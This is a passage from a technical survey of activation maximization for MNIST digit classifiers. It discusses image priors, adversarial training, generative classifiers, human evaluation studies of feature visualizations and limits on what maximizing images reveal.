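The classifier assigned full confidence to every resulting image, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. The classifier's confidence therefore cannot explain the difference in appearance. The comparison consists of printed examples, without a count of how many people could read them.

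Even the class-mean search does not show what the classifier would produce by itself. At its solution the gradient of the objective is zero, which gives

$$x^* = \bar{x}_k + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\, \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x}.$$

The image is the average digit plus a correction from the classifier. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the classifier's probability for the digit approaches 1, so the correction is small when that probability is close to 1, unless $\lambda$ is tiny. The average of thousands of 3s already looks like a blurred 3, so some of the digit shape came from the training images, as it did with Vasconcelos's guard units.

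The generator search has a similar advantage, because it pulls the code towards the average code of the chosen digit, which is computed using the labels. The density model has no term for a particular digit. If its search for "3" produces a 3 and its search for "7" produces a 7, and both start from the same image, the difference must come from the classifier. The density-model search therefore reveals more than the other searches about what the classifier contributes.

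The density model was a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a relative of the models that make up a deep belief network. It has the form

$$\log p(x) = \sum_j \log\bigl(1 + \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant},$$

where each $w_j$ is a pattern learned from the data, for instance a piece of a stroke. Its gradient is

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{1 + \exp(-w_j \cdot x - b_j)} - \Sigma^{-1} x.$$

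When part of the image matches a pattern, the fraction in front of that pattern approaches its full size and the gradient adds more of the pattern, which helps complete a stroke. The last term makes pixels fade, so a lone speck that matches no pattern only fades. Ordinary decay has the fading term but no patterns, so it can shrink speckle but can't replace it with strokes.

### From log p(x) to the most likely 3

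Adding $\log p(x)$ changes what the search is looking for. Multiplying Bayes' rule by $p(x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(k \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid k) + \log p(k).$$

The last term is the overall frequency of digit $k$. It is the same for every image, so it does not affect which image maximizes the left-hand side. That image is therefore the one with the highest $p(x \mid k)$, the most likely image of the class.

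The earlier image of static, with a probability of $10^{-300}$ among 3s, was a "3" with probability 0.9999. A slightly ambiguous handwritten 3 with a probability of $10^{-100}$ among 3s, $10^{-101}$ among 8s and practically zero among the other digits is a "3" with a probability of only 0.91, so maximizing confidence alone would select the static. With $\log p(x)$ included, the handwritten 3 has the higher total, about −233 compared with −693 for the static, because the penalty for being an improbable image far outweighs the small gain in confidence.

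The identity is exact only if both models are correct. In practice one network estimates $p(k \mid x)$ and another estimates $p(x)$, so Montavon and colleagues say the result holds "up to modeling errors". Among clear 3s, $\log p(x)$ also varies far more than $\log p(k \mid x)$. The classifier's probability might range from 0.999 to 0.99999, which changes its logarithm by about 0.001, while $\log p(x)$ can easily vary by ten or more. Once the search has reached images that the classifier confidently labels as a 3, the density model therefore determines nearly everything about their shape.

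The most likely image may not be typical of its class. Suppose 100 pixels along the edges of a stroke each have ink in 30% of 3s, independently of one another. Each pixel is more likely to be blank than inked, so the most likely pattern leaves all 100 blank. But a typical 3 has ink in about 30 of them, and the chance that all 100 are blank is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The maximizing image may therefore look cleaner than real handwriting. Montavon and colleagues also point out that no single image can fully represent a class with several distinct forms, such as 7s with and without a crossbar.

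A generator only approximates this objective, because a penalty on the code favours probable codes, which do not always produce probable images. If the codes for 3s and 8s lie on either side of the average code, a code halfway between them may be very probable and still produce a blend of the two digits that nobody writes.

### How strong the prior should be

Montavon and colleagues warn that the right strength for the prior depends on the purpose. If the density model fits its data too closely, the search mostly maximizes $p(x)$ and can hide the classifier's faults. A weaker prior is therefore better for checking the classifier, and for photographs a preference for natural colours can be enough. If the density model is too coarse, the search can end far from any real digit, so the picture no longer represents the class. This is the greater danger for someone who trusts the classifier and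 wants to learn what a correctly recognized class looks like.

A prior can easily hide a classifier's fault. Suppose a classifier gives a clean 3 a probability of 0.90, and the same 3 with a bright dot in the corner a probability of 0.9999. The dot raises $\log p_k$ by 0.105. If the density model assigns images with such a dot a probability a thousand times lower, the dot also lowers $\log p(x)$ by 6.9. The search therefore leaves the dot out, and the picture shows a clean 3. The dot would appear only if the investigator multiplied $\log p(x)$ by less than about 0.015.

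Here too, the result depends on whether the search maximizes the logit or the probability. If the other logits stay the same, the dot must raise the "3" logit by about 7.0. A search that maximizes $z_k + \log p(x)$ then keeps the dot, because it gains 7.0 from the logit and loses 6.9 from $\log p(x)$. This sum no longer follows from Bayes' rule, so the result is no longer the most likely 3, but the classifier has more influence over the image.

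Current methods for large image networks rely more on real data. Instead of maximizing activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how the activations in several hidden layers are distributed for real photographs of a class, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. It compares activations by rank. If three positions in the new image have activations of 5, 1 and 3, and the reference values are 2, 4 and 9, the targets become 9, 2 and 4, and the average squared difference is 6. Penalties on total variation and on the norm suppress noise.

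A 50-layer photograph classifier assigned 99.9% of the images made for it to the intended class, compared with 21.3% of those made by a standard search over waves. A separate model correctly classified 66.6% of the images, close to its 69.1% on real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated the images higher than those from the competing methods. These results show that the images are easier to understand, but this is partly because the method copies statistics from real examples of the class.

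Görgün and colleagues criticize generator priors because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the generator and which come from the network being studied. The same question applies to their reference photographs. Matching by rank also ignores where in the image an activation occurs, and they report that their method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. This could matter for digits, since a 6 and a 9 have similar strokes in different places.

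### Training on altered digits

The other approach changes the classifier. In adversarial training, each training step first looks for a small alteration that makes the network's loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered digit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

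$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner search is a close relative of activation maximization. It holds the weights fixed and follows the pixel gradient, but it maximizes the loss and must stay near a real digit. On MNIST it took 40 steps of 0.01 per pixel, starting from a random alteration, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

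Their ordinary convolutional network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient step had altered them. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Adversarial training needs a large enough network. Networks with too few filters learned to give the same digit for every image.

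A classifier with no hidden layer shows why this training reduces speckle. Give one digit the label $y = +1$ and the other the label $y = -1$, and let the score be $w \cdot x$. The worst allowed alteration lowers the score for the correct answer to

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Increasing the size of a weight now carries a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit, whichever pixel it belongs to. The benefit depends on the average of $y x_i$, which measures how closely the pixel's ink goes with the label. If a pixel has an average ink of 0.7 in 7s and 0.1 in 5s, the benefit is 0.3 per unit, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a weight there is worth having. If the averages are 0.05 and 0.01, the benefit is only 0.02, and the weight should go to zero. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so it keeps weights that help even slightly, which is how hundreds of small weights come to outweigh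 a stroke.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in such a classifier, trained to separate 5s from 7s with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Adversarial training removed the weights of weakly related pixels and reduced the sum of the weights' absolute values from 41.1 to 13.7. The worst alteration could therefore shift the score by 2.7 instead of 8.2. Accuracy on altered test digits rose from 15.0% to 74.7%. The paper lists 70.1% for the same classifier on unaltered test digits. That figure must be an error, because an attacker is also allowed to leave a digit unaltered and so cannot raise accuracy.

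For a convolutional network, the researchers plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of real test digits. With ordinary training, the gradient looked like noise. With adversarial training, it followed the edges of the strokes without any smoothing. Both plots used the same digits and no image prior, so the difference is direct evidence that the classifier had changed.

They then started from a real test digit and took gradient steps to raise the loss, keeping the norm of the total change to the image at or below 4. The limit during training had been 1.5. A change of 1.5 is enough to turn two blank pixels into full ink, while 4 is enough for 16 pixels, which could plausibly close the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The result looked like the original digit plus noise with the ordinary network, but often looked like a different digit with the adversarially trained networks.

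| Limit during training | Clean digits correct, ordinary (%) | Clean digits correct, adversarial (%) | Altered digits correct, ordinary (%) | Altered digits correct, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | 99.31 | 97.37 | 0.00 | 89.92 |
| 1.5 in total | 99.31 | 99.24 | 56.42 | 88.59 |

The two rows use different limits for the altered digits, so the last two columns cannot be compared across rows. Accuracy on clean digits barely drops with the total limit and drops by about two percentage points with the per-pixel limit.

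These pictures are not quite maximizing images, because the search started from handwriting and lowered the probability of the correct digit instead of raising that of a chosen one. If a 3 turns into an 8, the classifier's gradient supplied the extra strokes, but the rest of the 8 came from the original 3.

Work on larger images connects this effect with image priors. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared classifiers' pixel gradients with the gradient of the log-probability of the data, the direction that a density model adds to the search. The two became more alike as the classifiers became more robust, for all three kinds of robust training in the paper, but excessively robust classifiers of small photographs lost both accuracy and this similarity. Up to a point, then, robust training seems to give a classifier some of the information that a prior would otherwise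 have to supply.

### Growing a digit from noise

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding test, using gradient ascent from random noise to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 0.9. In the printed examples, which are for "1", an ordinary convolutional network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network both gave high confidence to unrecognizable images.

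This does not contradict the results of Tsipras and colleagues, because adversarial training covers only images near real digits. The Euclidean distance between an image of uniform noise and any black-and-white image is about 16, since each pixel contributes an average squared difference of one third. That is roughly ten times the distance of 1.5 that Tsipras and colleagues allowed in training. A limit of 0.3 per pixel also excludes most noise images. The training examples do little to constrain the network's outputs that far out, so a search that starts there can find a non-digit that the network classifies confidently before it gets near a real digit.

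Mądry and colleagues had found another possible reason in their network's first layer. Only three of its 32 filters were in use, and each had a single nonzero weight, so they acted as thresholds on individual pixels. For example, a filter that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5)$ gives zero for a blank pixel even after an attacker has raised it to 0.3. Such thresholds are an effective defence against small changes to each pixel, and they don't depend on the shapes of digits.

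Thresholds also interfere with gradient ascent. A pixel that starts below all three thresholds has a gradient of zero, so the search never changes it unless a regularizer does. Some of the original noise will then stay in the image, and a search that starts from a blank image may not change it. This may explain some of the leftover speckle, but it does not explain the network's high confidence in an unreadable image.

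### A classifier built from ten digit models

Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier that asks how well each digit class could have produced the image. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder learns a generator together with a probability for each code. To classify an image $x$, the program searches the codes of each digit's generator $G_k$ for the best compromise between a close copy and a probable code:

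$$\ell_k(x) = \max_u \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert G_k(u) - x \rVert^2 - D(u) \right] + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how heavily a poor copy is penalized, and $D(u)$ is larger for more unusual codes. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The result approximates $\log p(x \mid k)$, so this classifier models $p(x \mid k)$, which ordinary training does not model.

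Dividing by the total over all digits would bring back the confident answers for static. Schott and colleagues therefore add a constant $\eta$ to each term:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\alpha \ell_k) + \eta}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} \bigl( \exp(\alpha \ell_m) + \eta \bigr)}.$$

Suppose a clear 3 gives an exponential of 1 for "3" and nearly zero for the other digits. With $\eta = 0.0125$, its confidence is 0.9, the median the researchers aimed for on clean digits. An image of static might give $10^{-10}$ for "3" and $10^{-15}$ for each other digit. Without $\eta$, the confidence in "3" would be 0.9999, but with it each digit gets about 0.1. The researchers also tried this softmax on ordinary convolutional networks and saw no improvement on unrecognizable images, so the constant helps only when combined with the digit models.

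The next table gives the percentage of test digits that each classifier still got right after the most effective attack the researchers found for each digit. The classifier in the last row uses the same digit models but first rounds every pixel to blank or full ink.

| Classifier | No change | Total change up to 1.5 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
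| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Ten digit models | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Ten digit models, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network resists the kind of change it was trained on, but it does worse than the ordinary network when an attacker can change a few pixels completely. No classifier in the table is best against every kind of change. The smallest changes that fooled the ten-model classifier often produced images that looked like digits halfway between two classes, whereas those that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense to people.

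In the test that started from noise, the ten-model classifier gave no confident answers for images far from real digits. This is the desired result, but Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might have an unfair advantage in tests because its structure prevents an exact gradient calculation. Such an advantage can be large. A gradient attack suggested that the published adversarially trained network could withstand a median total change of more than 5, but an attack that needs no gradient lowered that figure to 1.4.

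The method is also hard to extend beyond digits. It needs a separate model and search for every class, and a preliminary version classified only 54% of small colour photographs correctly.

### What a recognizable 3 proves

If a search with an image prior produces a clear 3 for the output "3", this proves that at least one realistic 3 gets a high score, which the classifier's accuracy on test digits had already shown. The classifier may not need every stroke in the picture, because the prior completes the digit. For example, *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), which studies a 50-layer classifier on MNIST without activation maximization, reports that the classifier used a corner at the centre right as uncertain evidence for a 7 rather than a 2, since most 7s have this corner and most 2s do not. A maximizing image with a strong prior would show a complete 7 without singling out the corner.

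If an adversarially trained classifier produces the 3 without a prior, the strokes that the search added show that this classifier's score responds to stroke-like changes, at least near the images where the search took place. They are little evidence about an ordinary classifier with the same test accuracy, whose gradient can look like noise at the same digits. Someone who wants to understand an existing network therefore cannot rely on retraining it adversarially and inspecting the new one.

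In a classifier with ten digit models, a recognizable 3 is close to a direct view of what the "3" model has learned to draw. The image faithfully represents the classifier because the classifier uses that model to classify digits. For the same reason, the result is unsurprising and isn't evidence that digit classifiers in general contain such pictures.

For searches with a prior, a control experiment could separate the two contributions. Keep the prior, the starting images and the settings, and replace only the classifier:

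- **An untrained classifier** with random weights. If its images are just as sharp and digit-like, the sharpness comes from the prior.
- **A classifier trained with 3s and 8s relabelled as each other.** Its output "3" should now produce an 8. If a 3 still appears, the prior has supplied the class as well as the style, which could happen when the search is pulled towards the average 3.
- **A classifier trained on 3s with a small square added in one corner.** The square should appear in the image for "3" if the classifier relies on it. Raising the weight of the prior until the square disappears would measure how large a fault the prior can hide.

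People or a separate classifier should then name the digit in each image without knowing the intended one. With an untrained classifier and a prior that contains no class information, they should be right about one time in ten. A fair comparison requires rescaling the logits so that the pixel gradients of the trained and untrained networks have a similar typical length. Otherwise, the prior would dominate simply because an untrained network's logits barely change from image to image.

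Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with altered photographs is close to this design, since they kept the generator and changed what the classifier had learned. But all their classifiers had learned from correctly labeled photographs, so the experiment does not show how much of a picture would remain if the classifier had learned nothing. Montavon and colleagues kept the classifier and varied the prior. Their comparison shows that the prior affects realism, but it cannot show how much the classifier adds.

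## From 2021: tests of what the images tell us about the network

Even without an image prior, it is still unclear what a maximizing image means. The image pushes a single output to an extreme, while people who use a digit classifier care about how it classifies handwriting. Several studies published since 2019 test how much maximizing images reveal about those classifications.

### Same predictions, different maximizing images

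Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general form of the earlier example in which ink in the top-left pixel raised all ten logits equally. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to all ten logits. The new probability of digit $k$ is

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k + g)}{\sum_{m} \exp(z_m + g)} = \frac{e^{g} \exp(z_k)}{e^{g} \sum_{m} \exp(z_m)} = p_k.$$

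The factor $e^g$ cancels for every image, so the training loss and its gradient stay the same. But the gradient of a single logit becomes $\partial z_k/\partial x + \partial g/\partial x$.

For example, suppose a two-class network A takes two pixels as input and has the logits $z_3 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $z_8 = x_1 + x_2$. Adding $g = -3x_1 + 2x_2$ to both logits gives network B, with $z_3 = -x_1 + x_2$ and $z_8 = -2x_1 + 3x_2$.

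| Image | A: logit "3" | A: logit "8" | B: logit "3" | B: logit "8" | Probability of "3" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

With pixels between 0 and 1, the logit for "3" is highest at (1, 0) in network A and at (0, 1) in network B. The two networks give identical answers for every image, and both classify B's maximizing image for "3" as an 8 with a probability of 0.88. Since $g$ can be any function, we can't infer anything about the logit's maximizing image from the predictions alone.

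One could instead maximize the difference between two logits, where $g$ also cancels. In both networks $z_3 - z_8 = x_1 - 2x_2$, which is highest at (1, 0). In a digit classifier, maximizing $z_4 - z_9$ would show which changes most favour a 4 over a 9, but the network may not classify the resulting image as a 4. If the logits are 1 for "4", −20 for "9" and 6 for "7", the difference is large, at 21, but the network assigns almost all the probability to "7". Maximizing the log-probability avoids this problem because it compares the digit with every other digit, and $g$ cancels there as well.

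It is less clear how much the ambiguity matters in practice. Each logit is $\log p_k$ plus a term shared by all ten logits, and the predictions fix only $\log p_k$. In a real network, the shared term comes from the starting weights and the training, so it isn't arbitrary and may well contain something sensible. The proof shows only that low loss doesn't guarantee this.

Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the shared part often resembles a model of the data. If $\exp(z_k)$ is proportional to the probability that an image and the label $k$ occur together, then maximizing the logit finds the most probable example of $k$ under the classifier's implicit model. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network in the ordinary way on small colour photographs from 100 classes. They trained three more with extra penalties, which improved the implicit model's fit to the data, worsened it, or kept the logit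 gradients small. They then maximized logits from random starting images and had an independently trained classifier label the results.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Maximizing images given the intended label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Implicit model fits worse | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Implicit model fits better | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Small gradients | 76.6 | 80.1 |

None of the images looked realistic, but another classifier could usually identify those from the least accurate network. It usually could not identify those from a slightly more accurate one, so identifiable maximizing images are a poor sign of how well a network classifies. The penalties changed the predictions as well as the shared part of the logits, so the experiment does not isolate $g$.

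The ambiguity affects the score as well as the picture. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) measures how much a network has learned about a class by the highest logit that a search reaches. In the two-pixel example, network A reaches 2 for "3" and 2 for "8", while network B reaches 1 and 3. By this measure, B has learned three times as much about "8" as about "3", and A has learned the same amount about each, although the two networks always make the same predictions. The measure may still work when all the networks start from the same weights and are trained the same way, since their shared parts are then more likely to be similar.

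### Asking people to predict a unit's response

If a maximizing image shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a real image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, a large photograph classifier. Each unit was a feature map, with the responses of one filter averaged over the whole image. Each participant saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either synthetic images or photographs from the dataset.

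In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references did little better than that. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the figures were 72% and 91%. People familiar with such networks did no better than people who weren't.

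People can therefore learn something about a unit's response to real photographs from the synthetic images, but they learn more from the dataset examples that activate it most strongly. Those examples had the advantage of resembling the photographs people were asked about. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict its behaviour. They also took the two photographs in each question from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, so the task was about as easy as it could be. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* still calls searching only among dataset images a needless restriction, but the restriction seems to help human viewers.

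Synthetic images might have a different advantage, because a search might add only the part that a unit responds to. A photograph of a dog shows its eyes and the rest of its face together, so it can't reveal which of them activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested for this advantage in the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

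The study involved 323 people from a crowdsourcing site and two of its authors. The crowdworkers' average scores were:

| Reference images | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Synthetic | 67 (68 in the paper's abstract) |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66 to 67 |

Synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over the alternatives. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63%, so none of the references helped much. The two authors, who knew the task well, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. A fixed square may cover half of the relevant feature along with much else, so a more precise intervention might still reveal a benefit. Scores also varied much more between units than between types of reference image.

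A test that asks people to choose between two images can also overstate how well they understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a trial where the weakly activating references show that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out the picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the unit. If people still score above 50%, the task is measuring something besides their understanding.

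Such grouping by subject is probably easier with photographs, which could explain some of their lead in the first study. It can't easily explain all of it, because photographs still led by 73% to about 65% when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

The answers people can choose from also affect the results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at eight fooling images that resemble television static and chose the one that best matched a label such as "robin". *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on altered or synthetic images dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and response options. A digit experiment should therefore offer all ten digits and "none", instead of asking people to pick the best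 match from a short list.

### The nearest digit experiments

No published study seems to have repeated these two comparisons of synthetic and natural references with a digit classifier. Such a study would have to use hidden units rather than outputs, because participants tested on the output "3" could just pick the image of a 3. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) tested explanations of a digit classifier's errors on 349 people, but the explanations were the three most similar training digits, not synthetic images.

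Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, came closer. They took nine MNIST classifiers and used gradient ascent from random noise to make images on which two of them disagree. For classifiers A and B and the digits 3 and 7, the search raises the score

$$\min\bigl\{\, p_A(3),\; 1 - p_A(7),\; p_B(7),\; 1 - p_B(3) \,\bigr\},$$

where each classifier gives every digit a separate probability. If A gives 0.95 to "3" and 0.10 to "7", while B gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.20 to "3", the score is 0.80. The search can only raise it further by making B less confident in "3", since that is the weakest of the four conditions.

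Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and in 100 ordinary test digits. When both classifiers had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless, even for a classifier that had also trained on a variety of non-digits. Overall, the classifier built from ten digit models by Schott and colleagues predicted people's ratings best, but on the ordinary test digits alone it did worse than the label-only classifiers. Behaviour on synthetic images is therefore a poor guide to which classifier is closest to people on real handwriting. The synthetic images show where two classifiers disagree, which may differ from what either responds to most.

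In *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019) replaced the human viewer with another classifier. They trained a convolutional "teacher" on MNIST, then used activation maximization to make 60,000 images that the teacher classified with a probability above 0.99. The generator that produced the images had not been trained on real digits, so the strokes could not come from a prior learned from handwriting. They then trained new "student" classifiers on only these images, with the teacher's labels, and tested them on the usual test set of real digits.

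| Student | After training on real digits (%) | After training on maximizing images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the teacher | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Larger convolutional network | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| Network without convolutions | 94.8 | 48.9 |
| Support vector machine | 94.0 | 39.7 |
| Random forest (100 decision trees) | 92.1 | 23.2 |

This is the best evidence from digits that maximizing images contain information about how a network treats handwriting, because a student that had never seen a real digit could classify nearly all of them. But mainly other convolutional networks could use this information, and people may well have as much trouble with it as the random forest did. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested people only on images from a network that classifies small colour photographs. Five people gave the same label as the network for 16% to 40% of its maximizing images, and labelled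 84% to 93% of real photographs correctly.

The information was also spread over many images. A student trained on 400 maximizing images reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for one trained on 400 real digits. A figure with one image per digit contains far less of this information than the whole collection. The researchers chose how many images to generate by checking the student's accuracy on the test data, so the results may be slightly too high.

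### Does the image take the same route through the network?

A synthetic image and a real one can reach the same high output through different hidden units. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in Inception V1. For each layer, they measured how similarly the network's units respond to two images, using a correlation between the ranks of the activations. They did this for two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), for two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and for a maximizing image paired with a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{syn}}$). They put the last figure on a common scale:

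$$r = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

$r$ is 1 when the maximizing image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if the three similarities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, $r$ is 0.25.

$r$ was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Low values in the earliest layers are unsurprising, because synthetic images have unusual colours and textures. Low values in the middle layers are more worrying for the method, since researchers often describe the units there as detectors for parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should activate the units that cats activate. The late rise is only weak evidence that the network processes synthetic and natural images in the same way, because the search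 has forced the final output to be high. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that a method could pass this check and still be untrustworthy.

The same measurement would be easy to make on MNIST, with pairs of 3s, pairs of different digits and maximizing images for "3", but there seems to be no published result for digits. A network with one hidden layer would give a single value of $r$. Görgün and colleagues adjust an image until its hidden activations are distributed like those of real photographs. This optimizes something close to what is being measured, so their images should do better partly for that reason.

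Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its maximizing images misleading while barely changing its outputs on ordinary images.

### How far a maximum characterizes a function

The same paper includes a theorem about what anyone could learn from such images, however good the search. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and an observer knows exactly which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations and what those activations are. The observer must then predict the unit's activation for a new image.

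Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method based on the minimizing and maximizing images can guarantee a smaller error. An example with a single pixel shows why. One function stays close to 0 until the pixel reaches 0.99, then rises steeply to 1. Another rises almost to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.01, then rises slowly. Both have their minimum of 0 at a blank pixel and their maximum of 1 at full ink, but at half ink the first is close to 0 and the second is close to 1.

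Knowing that the unit is piecewise linear, or that its activation always rises with more ink, does not help the observer predict the new activation, or even be sure whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The observer can reliably tell which it is closer to if they know that the activation changes slowly enough with the image. Exact prediction is possible only for functions that are constant, or linear in a single pixel.

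A linear function of several pixels also fails. The earlier four-pixel classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3), and a second one, with weights (0.5, −1, 2, −3), both have their highest logit of 2.5 at (1, 0, 1, 0) and their lowest of −4 at (0, 1, 0, 1). But for an image with ink in only the first pixel, the earlier classifier gives 2 and the second gives 0.5.

The pixel bounds cause this failure. If the image's norm is fixed instead, the maximizing image of a linear classifier is a rescaled copy of the weights, and the observer can work out the weights' overall size and the bias from the highest and lowest logits. The observer can then calculate the logit of every image. This does not work in general for networks with hidden layers, because the direction that most increases the logit can differ from one region of images to another.

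The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst function that fits what the observer knows. Trained networks can be much easier to interpret than that worst case, and people reached 82% with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that maximizing images are suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and that investigators should always combine them with other evidence, such as dataset examples. In 2025, *Probing the Probes* cited the experiment with covered photographs and the route check as reasons to doubt how much synthetic images explain.

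### Checks to run on an MNIST network

Anyone with a trained MNIST classifier can test in an afternoon how far to trust its maximizing images. A convenient target to maximize is the logit for "3" minus the average of all ten logits. Subtracting the average cancels the shared function $g$, and unlike the log-probability, this target doesn't level off once the network is confident. The investigator should still record the probability of "3", because the network may classify the image as another digit even when the target is high.

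1. **Use many starting images and keep every result.** The nine starts of the 2009 experiment could easily miss a rare pattern, whereas 50 starts would miss one that attracts a twentieth of all starts only 8% of the time. The highest score need not belong to the clearest picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which maximizes responses in a model of human brain activity, found its cleanest face at a start that did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is fine for an illustration, but it favours recognizable images, so a fair figure should show all the results or a random selection.

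2. **Compare the score with its range on test digits.** Compute the target for every test image labelled 3. If these scores run from 4 to 18 and the maximizing image scores 90, it shows what the network does in a range that no handwritten 3 reaches. Run the search again and stop it at the median score of the real 3s. Strokes that appear only between 18 and 90 have little to do with how the network recognizes handwriting.

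3. **Put the highest-scoring test digits beside the synthetic image.** Add some digits from the middle and bottom of the range, since the top few may be as unusual as the synthetic image. Then test any feature that seems important. If the maximizing image for "3" has a conspicuous gap on the left, fill in that gap in a hundred real 3s and measure how far the target falls. Add the same amount of ink elsewhere in the same digits for comparison. It's best to write down the expected result beforehand, because almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards.

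4. **Train a second network from another random seed.** Keep the data, the design and the starting images of the search the same. Measure how closely the two networks' maximizing images correlate, pixel by pixel, and compare this with the correlation between different starts in one network. If the figures are 0.2 and 0.7, most of the picture is peculiar to one training run. Also feed each network's images to the other, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did with their fooling images. Agreement between the networks does not make an image meaningful to people. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) treats recognition by an independent model as evidence of shared structure and recognition by people as a stronger requirement, and two networks trained on the same digits can easily share a cue that no person would notice.

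## From 2024: computing the maximizing input directly from the weights

Researchers can prove which image maximizes an output of a very small ReLU network or a classifier with no hidden layer, but neither classifies digits as well as larger networks do. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied a network that has a hidden layer and classifies digits well, and whose maximizing input can be computed from the weights with standard linear algebra.

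### A hidden layer that multiplies

In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit forms two weighted sums of the pixels and multiplies them:

$$h_j = (u_j \cdot x)(w_j \cdot x).$$

There is no ReLU, so no unit ever switches off. With output weights $V_{kj}$ and no biases, the logit for digit $k$ is

$$z_k = \sum_j V_{kj}\,(u_j \cdot x)(w_j \cdot x) = x^\top \Bigl( \sum_j V_{kj}\, u_j w_j^\top \Bigr) x.$$

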